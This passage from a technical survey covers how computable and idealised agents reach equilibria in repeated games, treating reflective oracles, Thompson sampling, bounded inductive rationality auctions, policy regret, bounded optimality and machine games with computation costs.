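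The oracle may have to randomize its answers with unequal odds. If matching on tails is worth only half a point to the matcher, the matcher is indifferent only when *h* = 1/3. The mismatcher still asks the same kind of question, but the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and that every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Stag Hunt, the oracle determines which of three equilibria occurs: both players hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability one half.

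### Passing the tests without solving the halting problem

A reflective oracle also lets a player pass all of the testing opponent's tests. In round 2ⁿ, the player asks the oracle, with *p* = 1/2, about a program that runs program *n* on its own index and outputs 0 if the result is 0 and 1 otherwise. The player cooperates if the answer is 0 and defects if it is 1. If program *n* halts, the rules require the oracle to answer correctly. If program *n* never halts, the oracle may give either answer, but either action is safe.

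This player defects in all other rounds and averages 4. The answers to the same questions also give a best response to the repaying opponent under discounting. In both cases, the oracle separates the sets A and B without revealing which programs halt.

For the same reason, the oracle does not let a player check whether a policy is optimal. Against an opponent that always defects, the lapsing policy is optimal if and only if M never halts. A player can ask the oracle about a program that runs M and outputs 1 if M halts. The oracle answers 1 if M halts, but it may also answer 1 if M never halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. A checker that was reliable with every reflective oracle would do this, so no such checker exists. A player with a reflective oracle can therefore play a best response but has no general way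 to confirm that a given policy is one.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and consider the class of strategies that programs can carry out with coin tosses and calls to that oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best responses to beliefs about the class, because the oracle removes two obstacles that stop ordinary programs from computing these responses.

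One obstacle is that no program can list all computable strategies. With the oracle, every program can count as a strategy, even one that may never return an action. Suppose that, after some history, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers 1 for every *p* below 0.3 and 0 for every *p* above 0.5. A player can use binary search to look for the point where the answers change, and treat that point as the program's probability of outputting 1. The oracle in effect divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two actions. A player can then list all programs, give each one a positive probability, and compute forecasts from the resulting belief.

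The other obstacle is ties. The player can ask the oracle, as in matching pennies, about a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action is better, instead of estimating the values of the two actions. The answer identifies the better action if there is one. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal.

Under discounting, the class therefore contains an exact best response to every opponent in the class and to every belief of the kind described above. Each player can then assign positive probability to the other's best response, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues also show that when players already know each other's strategies, any computable game with any number of players has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every strategy belongs to the class.

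The class meets most of Nachbar's neutrality conditions, including closure under relabelling. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) identify the one it violates, which requires every randomised strategy to have a deterministic counterpart. Their counterexample is a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle what the *t*-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. If that program is a deterministic strategy, the oracle's answer is certain, so the counterexample is certain to take the opposite action. Each deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes an action in some round that the counterexample never takes in that round.

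Nachbar's argument depends on this condition to get from deterministic strategies to randomised ones. With a reflective oracle, that step fails in matching pennies, because although a deterministic best response to the player's belief exists, the class contains only randomised ones.

### How a program can approach the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a second program could calculate how likely the oracle is to answer 1 to a question about the second program's own output, and then output the less likely answer. The second program would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, and the prediction would be wrong.

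Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists, but their proof does not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues construct one that is limit-computable. A program goes through a list of all possible questions and builds a table of provisional answers. At stage *k*, the table covers the first *k* questions and lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each, in multiples of 2^−k. The program runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether their outputs are consistent with the table. If they are, it adds another question and makes the probabilities finer. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and changes earlier entries.

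A reflective oracle exists, so at least one sequence of tables can continue forever. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often, and the answers converge. But a wrong table can pass every check for a million stages and fail at the next, because a program in one of the early questions only then halts. The number of possible tables also grows quickly, from 25 at stage 2 to about 1.3 × 10³⁰ at stage 10.

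Some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that when a program never halts, an oracle can divide its missing probability arbitrarily, so every strategy, however complex, is playable with some reflective oracle. The results on limit-computable agents therefore depend on choosing a suitable oracle.

### Which agents reach an equilibrium

If the players know the repeated game and each optimises against a belief that covers the whole class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that their play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues stated this in 2016 as an immediate consequence of their construction. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three 2016 authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully prove the result, and they supply a proof. They also drop the requirement that each player know that the others are Bayesian.

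In matching pennies, very impatient players of this kind end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Each player follows the oracle's answer about which action is better, and the answers become random as the two actions come to have the same value, so the players randomise without a rule that requires it.

Bayesian players can fail if they do not know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players unknowingly play matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always chooses heads, so they average 2/3 and 1/3. Each believes that any departure from its own pattern would very probably lead to a payoff of 0 forever. Neither learns that this is false, because neither ever tests it, even though both beliefs contain a grain of truth. Either player could win every round by responding to the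 other's pattern. If they knew the rules, they would not fear a payoff of 0 forever, because tossing a coin guarantees an expected payoff of one half in each round.

The main convergence theorem of 2016 therefore uses Thompson sampling agents instead. Such an agent draws one possible environment at random from its current belief, plays an optimal strategy for it for a while, and then draws again. Each period has to cover all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight, and the periods get longer because that fraction shrinks towards zero. With δ = 0.9, a period that covers half of the remaining weight lasts 7 rounds, and one that covers 99% lasts 44. The random draws make the agent try actions that a cautious Bayesian agent would avoid.

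If all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments built from the same oracle, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the players don't initially know that they have opponents. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

Like the eventual optimality that Fortnow and Whang use, this standard ignores losses caused by learning. An agent that samples the hypothesis that its opponent always cooperates may defect and provoke permanent punishment. It can still meet the standard once it has learned to defect in every round. The players may also remain wrong about histories that never occur, so the equilibrium they approach need not be subgame-perfect.

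Foster and Young's impossibility result seems to rule out any such convergence in matching pennies with slightly altered payoffs, because rational players would almost never be exactly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' payoffs must be computable, whereas Foster and Young draw them from a continuous distribution. They add that the oracle can adjust the forecasts until two actions tie exactly, by how it divides the missing probability of programs that never halt. This explains why the two results are compatible, but it doesn't extend convergence to randomly drawn payoffs, which are almost never computable.

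### Agents that also predict themselves

An agent that can ask about other users of the oracle can also ask about itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply this to Self-AIXI, which earlier researchers had proposed. AIXI works out an optimal plan for all later rounds, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions from its past behaviour and chooses the best current action given those predictions. In their convergence argument, the earlier researchers assumed that the agent's belief about itself covers the strategy it follows, but they did not give a class of strategies for which this is true. Strategies that use a reflective oracle form such a class, although another technical assumption in the argument remains unproved.

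In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend self-prediction by giving agents beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class of universes that includes all computable ones and gives the agents' beliefs a grain of truth.

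Self-prediction changes what the agents choose in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, which compares the effects of each action while treating the opponent's choice as independent, so they defect even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If one of these agents believes its opponent will match its choice with probability *c*, whatever that choice is, it expects 3*c* from cooperating and *c* + 4(1 − *c*) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if *c* is above 2/3.

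Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. They also prove that an agent whose beliefs favour simple universes always believes that it has some statistical connection to its environment, because a universe that contains similar agents takes less code to describe. This result does not show that the connection is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile, which in the example requires *c* to exceed 2/3.

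Their work also changes the standard of optimality. A best response takes the opponent's strategy as fixed, which in a single round always favours defecting. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory would say it is wrong to hold the strategy fixed when the opponent is a copy. Computability results cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which action is rational.

### One oracle for everyone, and no program that runs it

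These convergence results all assume that the players share the same oracle. This assumption is substantial because different reflective oracles can select different equilibria. If one player's oracle selects hunting stag and the other's selects hunting hare, the first player gets 0 and the second gets 2. The shared oracle therefore supplies part of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

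The agents are consistent, but no computer can run them exactly. A computer could instead run the search for a reflective oracle for a limited time in each round and act on the current answers. With more time, the answer to any given question approaches its final value, but no program can always determine when it is close enough, because such a program could compute the oracle by waiting until then. Two players that run the same search but stop at different stages may also use different answers and so fail to predict each other.

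An agent that stops the search after a computable number of steps is an ordinary program, so all the earlier limits apply to it. Against the testing opponent, its average payoff is at most 1, however long it searches in each round, while the ideal agent's average payoff is 4.

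## Bounded inductive rationality as a standard a computable agent can meet

Agents with a reflective oracle can play best responses to one another, but no computer can run such agents. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard that an ordinary program can provably meet. They judge an agent by how it learns over an endless sequence of decisions, and compare it only with the hypotheses in a chosen class, such as those a program can compute within some time limit. An agent that meets the standard is called a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

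An example shows why bounded inductive rationality does not require the best choice in every decision. An agent can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or a box. The box holds 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payoff in this decision, and nothing if it takes the box. An agent that knew it would take the sure payoff would prefer the box, and one that knew it would take the box would prefer the sure payoff. So no deterministic agent that fully understands its own program can take the option it knows to be better.

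### Promises and tests

In round *t*, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Later rounds may depend on earlier choices, so a repeated game against a reactive opponent fits the model. But the agent tries to maximise only the current round's reward. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not take.

The agent also estimates the reward it will get. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round *t*, the first condition is that the estimates do not exceed the rewards on average in the limit:

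$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0 .$$

This condition is weak on its own, since an agent could always choose the worst option and estimate 0.

The second condition concerns hypotheses. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and attaches a promise $h_t$, the reward that following the recommendation should bring. It outpromises the agent when $h_t > e_t$. Let *B* be the set of rounds in which this happens. For every hypothesis in the class, either *B* must be finite, or there must be a set *M* of test rounds, in all of which the agent took the recommended option, such that

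$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\ \to\ -\infty\quad\text{as } T \text{ increases through } B .$$

The sum is the hypothesis's record. An agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis's higher promises only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the total shortfall grows without limit.

In the box problem, the hypothesis "take the sure payoff", with a promise of 1/2, always yields exactly that, so its record stays at 0. By the second condition, it can outpromise a BRIA only finitely often, so the agent's estimate is eventually always at least 1/2. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must then be at least 1/2. The box is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure payoff in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

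Oesterheld and colleagues show that a seemingly simpler method, trying several policies and keeping the one with the highest average reward, can favor a worse policy. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list in each round and receives that number as its reward. It tries "take the largest" mainly when every number is below 1/2, and "take the smallest number above 1/2" mainly when the numbers are larger. "Take the largest" then has the lower average, although it is never the worse choice. Promises avoid this problem because they can vary with the numbers on offer, so each reward in the record is compared with what was promised for that round.

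### An auction for control

The algorithm that meets the standard holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency, and its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows to infinity, but the average amount handed out per round tends to zero.

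Suppose option X always gives a reward of 0.5 and option Y always gives 0.2. An accurate hypothesis recommends X and promises 0.5, while an exaggerated one recommends Y and promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 1/(10*n*) at the end of round *n*.

| Round | Accurate hypothesis's bid | Exaggerated hypothesis's bid | Reward | Exaggerated hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
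|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 92 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.2 | 0.201 |
| 1,839 | 0.5 | 0.50004 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

The exaggerated hypothesis wins in round 1 and loses most of its wealth. After that, it can win only when its allowance has brought its wealth back above 0.5, and each wait is about 20 times as long as the one before. By round 1,839 it has been tested four times and fallen short by 0.7 each time, so its record is −2.8 and will keep falling. By then, the agent's own estimates have exceeded its rewards by a total of 1.61, less than a thousandth per round. The next test comes near round 37,000.

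The general proof uses the same accounting. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never becomes negative, and the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the currency it has handed out, which is a vanishing amount per round. If a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often, its wealth must be below its promise each time. Since its allowance grows without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

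### What such an agent can achieve

A program can run the auction for any class of hypotheses that a program can list, by adding the hypotheses a few at a time. If running each hypothesis takes time proportional to some function *g*(*t*), the whole auction takes time proportional to *g*(*t*)*q*(*t*), where *q* can grow as slowly as one likes.

The extra factor cannot disappear entirely if the class contains every hypothesis computable in time proportional to *g*(*t*). If the agent ran within that limit, some hypothesis in the class could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1, so the agent would never test it. Yet the hypothesis would outpromise the agent whenever the agent's estimate was below 1. The same argument shows that no computable agent can meet the standard for the class of all computable hypotheses. Like the Bayesian agents of the previous section,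 the agent must be more powerful than the hypotheses it considers.

Checking is no easier under this standard. In the earlier choice between X and Y, a policy could run the auction until a program M halts on its own index, then always take Y with an estimate of 0.2. If M never halts, the policy meets the standard. If M halts, the accurate hypothesis outpromises the agent in every later round but is never tested again, so the policy fails the standard. A general checker would therefore decide the halting problem. But an agent that always runs the auction does not need a checker, because a single proof shows that the auction meets the standard for every possible sequence of decisions.

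If an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option that pays at least some known amount, a BRIA's average reward is guaranteed in the limit to be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA by offering it bad deals that it is free to decline.

A similar guarantee covers rewards that are fixed but too hard to predict. Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take either a known amount or a reward equal to the 2^*t*-th binary digit of π. These digits appear to behave like coin tosses, although nobody has proved it. If the agent cannot predict them better than chance, it learns to take the known amount when it is above 1/2 and the digit when it is below. When the known amount alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, the agent averages 0.55, compared with 0.5 for always taking the digit and 0.45 for the known amount.

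### From logical induction to decisions

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) partly inspired the auction. It considers a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them. The probabilities are treated as market prices. If the reasoner assigns 50% to a statement, traders can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If late decimal digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor therefore learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is 7.

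An agent could try to use these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this approach because of a problem Garrabrant identified. Suppose the agent can take 5 dollars or 10, and a wealthy trader pushes the market's forecast for taking 10 down to zero. The agent then always takes 5. Bets on what happens if it takes 10 are never settled, so the trader loses no money on the false forecast, and it never gets corrected. A BRIA avoids this problem because it has to test the hypothesis that recommends taking 10.

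Testing disrupts decisions more than beliefs. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explains that a market can test an untried trader by giving it a tiny sum and seeing whether the sum grows, which barely affects prices. But an agent has to follow advice about what to do in order to test it. A BRIA therefore makes bad choices infinitely often, though ever more rarely, while a logical inductor's probabilities converge.

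Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm is impractical and that its convergence bounds are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The BRIA auction improves on this in one respect, because the computation it uses per round is known and only slightly more than the hypotheses use, but this does not establish how many rounds it needs.

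### Regret, and opponents that react

Regret minimisation is a more established standard, which the no-regret opponents mentioned earlier meet. An agent's regret is the amount by which the best of a fixed set of alternatives would have beaten it in hindsight. The standard requires regret per round to tend to zero. Unlike the BRIA criterion, it comes with bounds for finite play. For choices among *k* actions, one standard algorithm's regret after *T* rounds grows no faster than √(*Tk* log *k*).

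These bounds hold even if the opponent reacts to the agent's earlier actions, but they may then no longer measure anything useful. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret changes the agent's action in each round while leaving the opponent's reactions as they were. They propose policy regret, which asks what the agent would have earned if it had used the alternative from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. Let $u_t$ be the payoff in round *t* as a function of the agent's actions so far. For an agent that plays $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and an alternative that always plays *y*, the two measures are

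$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary regret:}\quad &\max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},y)-u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)\bigr],\\
\text{policy regret:}\quad &\max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(y,\ldots,y)-u_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The table compares them in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever.

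| Policy | Average payoff | Ordinary regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary regret counts against the cooperator because defecting in any round would have earned 4 instead of 3 if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. An agent can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent into punishing it, since every alternative then looks equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) notes that two players who minimise ordinary regret in the repeated prisoner's dilemma end up defecting. With that paper's payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much, but their ordinary regret grows in proportion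 to the number of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a related objection to regret minimisation that applies even within a single round. Suppose that an agent takes option X with probability *p*, and that its environment can predict *p* but not the outcome of its coin toss. X pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the alternative pays *p*/4 more. Always taking X earns 3/4, the highest expected reward, but has a regret of 1/4. An agent that minimises regret would therefore never take X, which has no regret but earns only 1/4, the lowest expected reward.

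The example is a version of Newcomb's problem, on which decision theorists disagree. A causal decision theorist would defend the alternative, since it yields a higher reward whatever the environment has predicted. BRIAs' choices generally agree with evidential decision theory, because BRIAs learn only from what follows the choices they actually make.

In the problem of the box, a deterministic agent cannot keep its regret low. If it takes the sure payoff in a fraction *f* of the rounds, it earns *f*/2 per round. In hindsight, the sure payoff was worth 1/2 in every round and the box was worth *f* on average, so regret per round is at least 1/4 for any *f*. An agent can avoid this only by randomizing in a way its environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always do this, but they do not want a theory of rationality to depend on randomization.

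Policy regret removes the distortion, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. For any player, Arora and colleagues construct an opponent that penalises the player in every later round if it starts with a particular action. The player takes that action with some probability *p*, so its expected policy regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to *pT*, while its ordinary regret is zero.

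An agent can achieve low policy regret when the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds. Arora and colleagues have the agent repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block as a single decision. Actions from before a block can then affect only its first *m* rounds. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret grows like *T*^(2/3), so the regret per round falls by a factor of ten each time *T* grows a thousandfold.

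Liu and colleagues extend this approach by comparing the agent with alternatives that may react to the history and change over time, and they prove that limits on memory are still necessary. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise assumes an opponent that responds only to the learner's last *m* policies, so repeating one policy long enough reveals the opponent's settled response.

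### When two such agents play each other

Two bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for BRIAs. If a mixture of outcomes gives each player more than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action, then for any classes of hypotheses, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to playing that mixture in the long run.

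On the scale used in earlier sections, the maximin payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 1. Suppose both agents always estimate 2 and cooperate in 90% of rounds, so each averages at least 2.7. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 2, while the other defects. Whatever the tested hypothesis recommends, the testing agent earns at most 1, so the hypothesis's record keeps falling and the agent may keep rejecting it.

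The criterion lets an agent choose its own test rounds, and in this construction the agent tests "defect" only when defecting is bound to yield a low reward. The two agents also have to coordinate their tests. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the standard, but it doesn't show that independently designed agents will cooperate.

Every BRIA averages at least its maximin payoff if its class of hypotheses includes the simplest ones. This guarantee is trivial in matching pennies, where the maximin payoff is −1, the lowest possible payoff.

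Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate. The two always make the same choice, so defecting always earns the payoff for mutual defection. But if some hypotheses can time their defections independently of the copy's, for example by using random numbers, they can earn 4 and cooperation breaks down. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect, and he was still unsure whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning. One version of the paper gives a result about Nash equilibrium under extra assumptions.

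### The opponent that never forgives

Against the testing opponent, which punishes a single wrong answer forever, no program averages more than 1. A computable BRIA reaches that limit if its class includes the hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1. Defecting always yields at least the promised 1, so the agent must average at least 1. A fixed policy of always defecting also reaches the limit, without any learning.

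The criterion performs much worse against the opponent in the table above, which punishes the first defection forever. "Always cooperate" is a best response there, averages 3, and can be played by a one-line program. But an agent that always cooperates is not a BRIA if its class includes the hypothesis "defect" with a promise of 4. Its rewards are 3, so its estimates must be below 4 infinitely often, and each time the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. To meet the criterion, the agent has to test the hypothesis by defecting, but a single test brings permanent punishment, and the agent averages at most 1 from then on.

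The agent does poorly partly because it is myopic. Against tit for tat, a test loses little payoff because the punishment ends as soon as the player cooperates again. But defecting always earns more in the current round, so a BRIA that considers the right hypotheses still learns to defect, and averages 1 per round instead of 3.

Oesterheld suggests a version in which hypotheses promise the discounted total of future rewards, though he has not analysed it in detail. A hypothesis with a good long-term plan would have to lower its promise because other hypotheses might win control and spoil the plan. This version might learn to cooperate with tit for tat. If it kept the same testing rule, it would still fail against permanent punishment, because some hypothesis would recommend defecting and promise more than 3, and the agent would have to try it.

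Every agent that does not know its opponent faces this risk, so any standard meant for all opponents arguably has to excuse some early mistakes, as eventual optimality does. This defense is weaker for an agent that has its opponent's code. Such an agent may be able to prove that defecting would be disastrous in the long run, yet the criterion still requires a test. The agent's designer could leave the dangerous hypothesis out of the class, but would have to know in advance which hypotheses are dangerous.

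Even without permanent punishment, a guarantee in the limit can take a very long time to have any effect. Oesterheld and colleagues give 1/(*n i*²) as an example of a suitable allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Suppose the tenth hypothesis starts with nothing and would earn 1 in every round, while the agent currently earns 0.5 by following another. The tenth hypothesis then needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to win its first auction. A more generous allowance of 1/(√*n i*²) also meets the requirements and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds. But it also gives bad hypotheses more to spend, which raises the upper bound on the agent's total overestimation over a million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300.

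The delay does not affect the long-run average payoff. But for a player with a discount factor of 0.9, the first 57 rounds carry more than 99.7% of the total weight, and the criterion does not restrict how an agent plays them.

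## Treating computation as a cost

Most of the results so far assume that a player can compute for any finite time before acting, without penalty. A real player has a particular machine and often a deadline, so several proposals include these limits in the problem the player solves.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose that designers look for the best program that a given machine can run. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that fit on machine *M*, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in a set of environments **E**. A bounded-optimal program is

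$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Slow computation lowers *V* even without a separate penalty for computation time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. In tournament chess, a program that searched every possible continuation would run out of time before finding the best move.

In an older proposal by I. J. Good, an agent finds the best computation for each decision, allowing for the time and effort that deliberating takes. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best computation also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Under bounded optimality, the designer does the optimising beforehand and the agent only runs the result.

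A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since this set is finite, at least one program must be best. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists even where no best response does, as with the waiting opponent, which gives a higher payoff the longer the player waits before first defecting. Suppose the player must be an automaton with *n* states. It sees only defection while it waits, so if it has not defected by round *n*, it will repeat a state and wait forever. The best such automaton first defects in round *n* and then always defects. Its average payoff is 4 − 3/(*n* + 1), or about 3.97 with 100 states.

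Russell and Subramanian prove that certain simple agents are bounded-optimal. Their main example is a mail sorter that has to read a postcode before the next letter arrives. It runs a sequence of recognition procedures, each with a known running time and accuracy. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate procedure it has completed.

Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have accuracies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time in 30% of cases, so its expected accuracy is 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time in 50% of cases, so its expected accuracy is 0.25, and no sequence of the three procedures does better.

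In a simulation with 40 procedures, the best sequence outperformed the best single procedure by about 7% at six letters per minute. The procedures formed about a trillion sequences of increasing accuracy, but dynamic programming can find the best one without trying them all, by building it up from the best shorter sequences. The designer can verify optimality here because two numbers describe everything relevant about each procedure, which is not true of arbitrary programs.

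Russell and Subramanian accept that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. They also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine once the environment is complex enough. One program can meet this standard for many deadlines by running, in turn, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the simplest case it needs a machine four times as fast. A factor of two covers the time spent on the earlier programs, and another covers deadlines that fall between powers of two.

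### Paying for the computation used

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, include computation in the payoffs of the game. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which reads the player's private information and outputs an action. In an ordinary game with *m* players, player *i*'s payoff depends on everyone's private information *t* and actions *a*. In a machine game it also depends on the complexity *c* of each player's computation:

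$$u_i(t_1,\ldots,t_m;\ a_1,\ldots,a_m;\ c_1,\ldots,c_m).$$

Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or the effort of switching to a new program. In the simplest case, a player receives its ordinary payoff minus the cost of its own computation.

In one of their examples, a single player must say whether a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ is prime. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. Without computing costs, the player should test the number and answer correctly. If the test costs 2, answering correctly earns a net 0, so declining is better. Always answering "composite" requires no test, but about 3% of these numbers are prime, so it loses about 27 on average.

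The program that declines is best overall, but for each particular number another program does better. If the number is prime, a program that prints "prime" earns 2 and does almost no computation. The difficulty is knowing which program to use, as with the trivial answers to the finding question.

Rock-paper-scissors no longer has an equilibrium if randomising costs more than playing a fixed action. Suppose a deterministic program costs 1 and a randomising program costs 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action earns at least as much as any random mixture and costs 1 less to play. So neither player would randomise in an equilibrium, and the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions.

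The equilibrium also disappears if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and further steps are not, because a program that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times cannot produce a probability of exactly one third. It can toss twice, play rock, paper or scissors after three of the four results, and repeat the two tosses after the fourth. If it stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the bias is less than 10^−3,010, so the players can still come extremely close to an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free, the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, the payoffs are computable and the possible private information is finite.

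Charging for memory can also make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where the standard theory predicts constant defection. The best reply to tit for tat is to play the same strategy until the last round and then defect, but counting rounds takes memory. In Halpern and Pass's version, the machine receives the opponent's last action as input, so tit for tat needs no memory. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, but in a 100-round game with a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 0.00005 at the start. If memory costs more than that, neither player can do better than tit for tat against the other.

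If costs can be set freely, the theory risks explaining any behavior. Halpern and Pass admit that any computable strategies form an equilibrium if all other programs have high enough costs. They reply that people keep using strategies they know are not optimal, because changing takes effort. Experimenters could also test the explanation of tit for tat by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less.

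The more serious limitation for checking optimality is that the model reduces a player's utility for the computation used to run a machine, but not for the computation used to find the best one. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know which machine is best from experience or analysis. The model can justify settling for an ε-best response, since a player has no reason to switch if the disutility of switching exceeds ε, the most it could gain. It does not explain how the player knows that its strategy is within ε of optimal.

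### Equilibria with three or more players

Two players can find an equilibrium of a repeated game in polynomial time, using the folk theorem's cycle and threat. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that this approach fails with three players. Even computing how severe a threat can be is NP-hard, because two players may have to randomise to hold the third to its minmax payoff.

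Their main result also covers every other way of finding an equilibrium. The construction adds a player called the critic to any game. In each round, the critic names one of the original players, called actors, and an alternative action for that actor. The actor then pays the critic whatever it would have gained in the original game by switching to that action. If the actor would have lost by switching, the critic pays it the difference. All other payoffs are zero.

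If the original game is the prisoner's dilemma and both actors cooperate, the critic can gain 4 − 3 = 1 by naming one of them and the action "defect". Every player can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least zero, and the payoffs always add up to zero, so everyone's expected payoff is zero in any equilibrium of the repeated game. The critic therefore never has a profitable choice in equilibrium, so both actors defect in every round even though the game is repeated.

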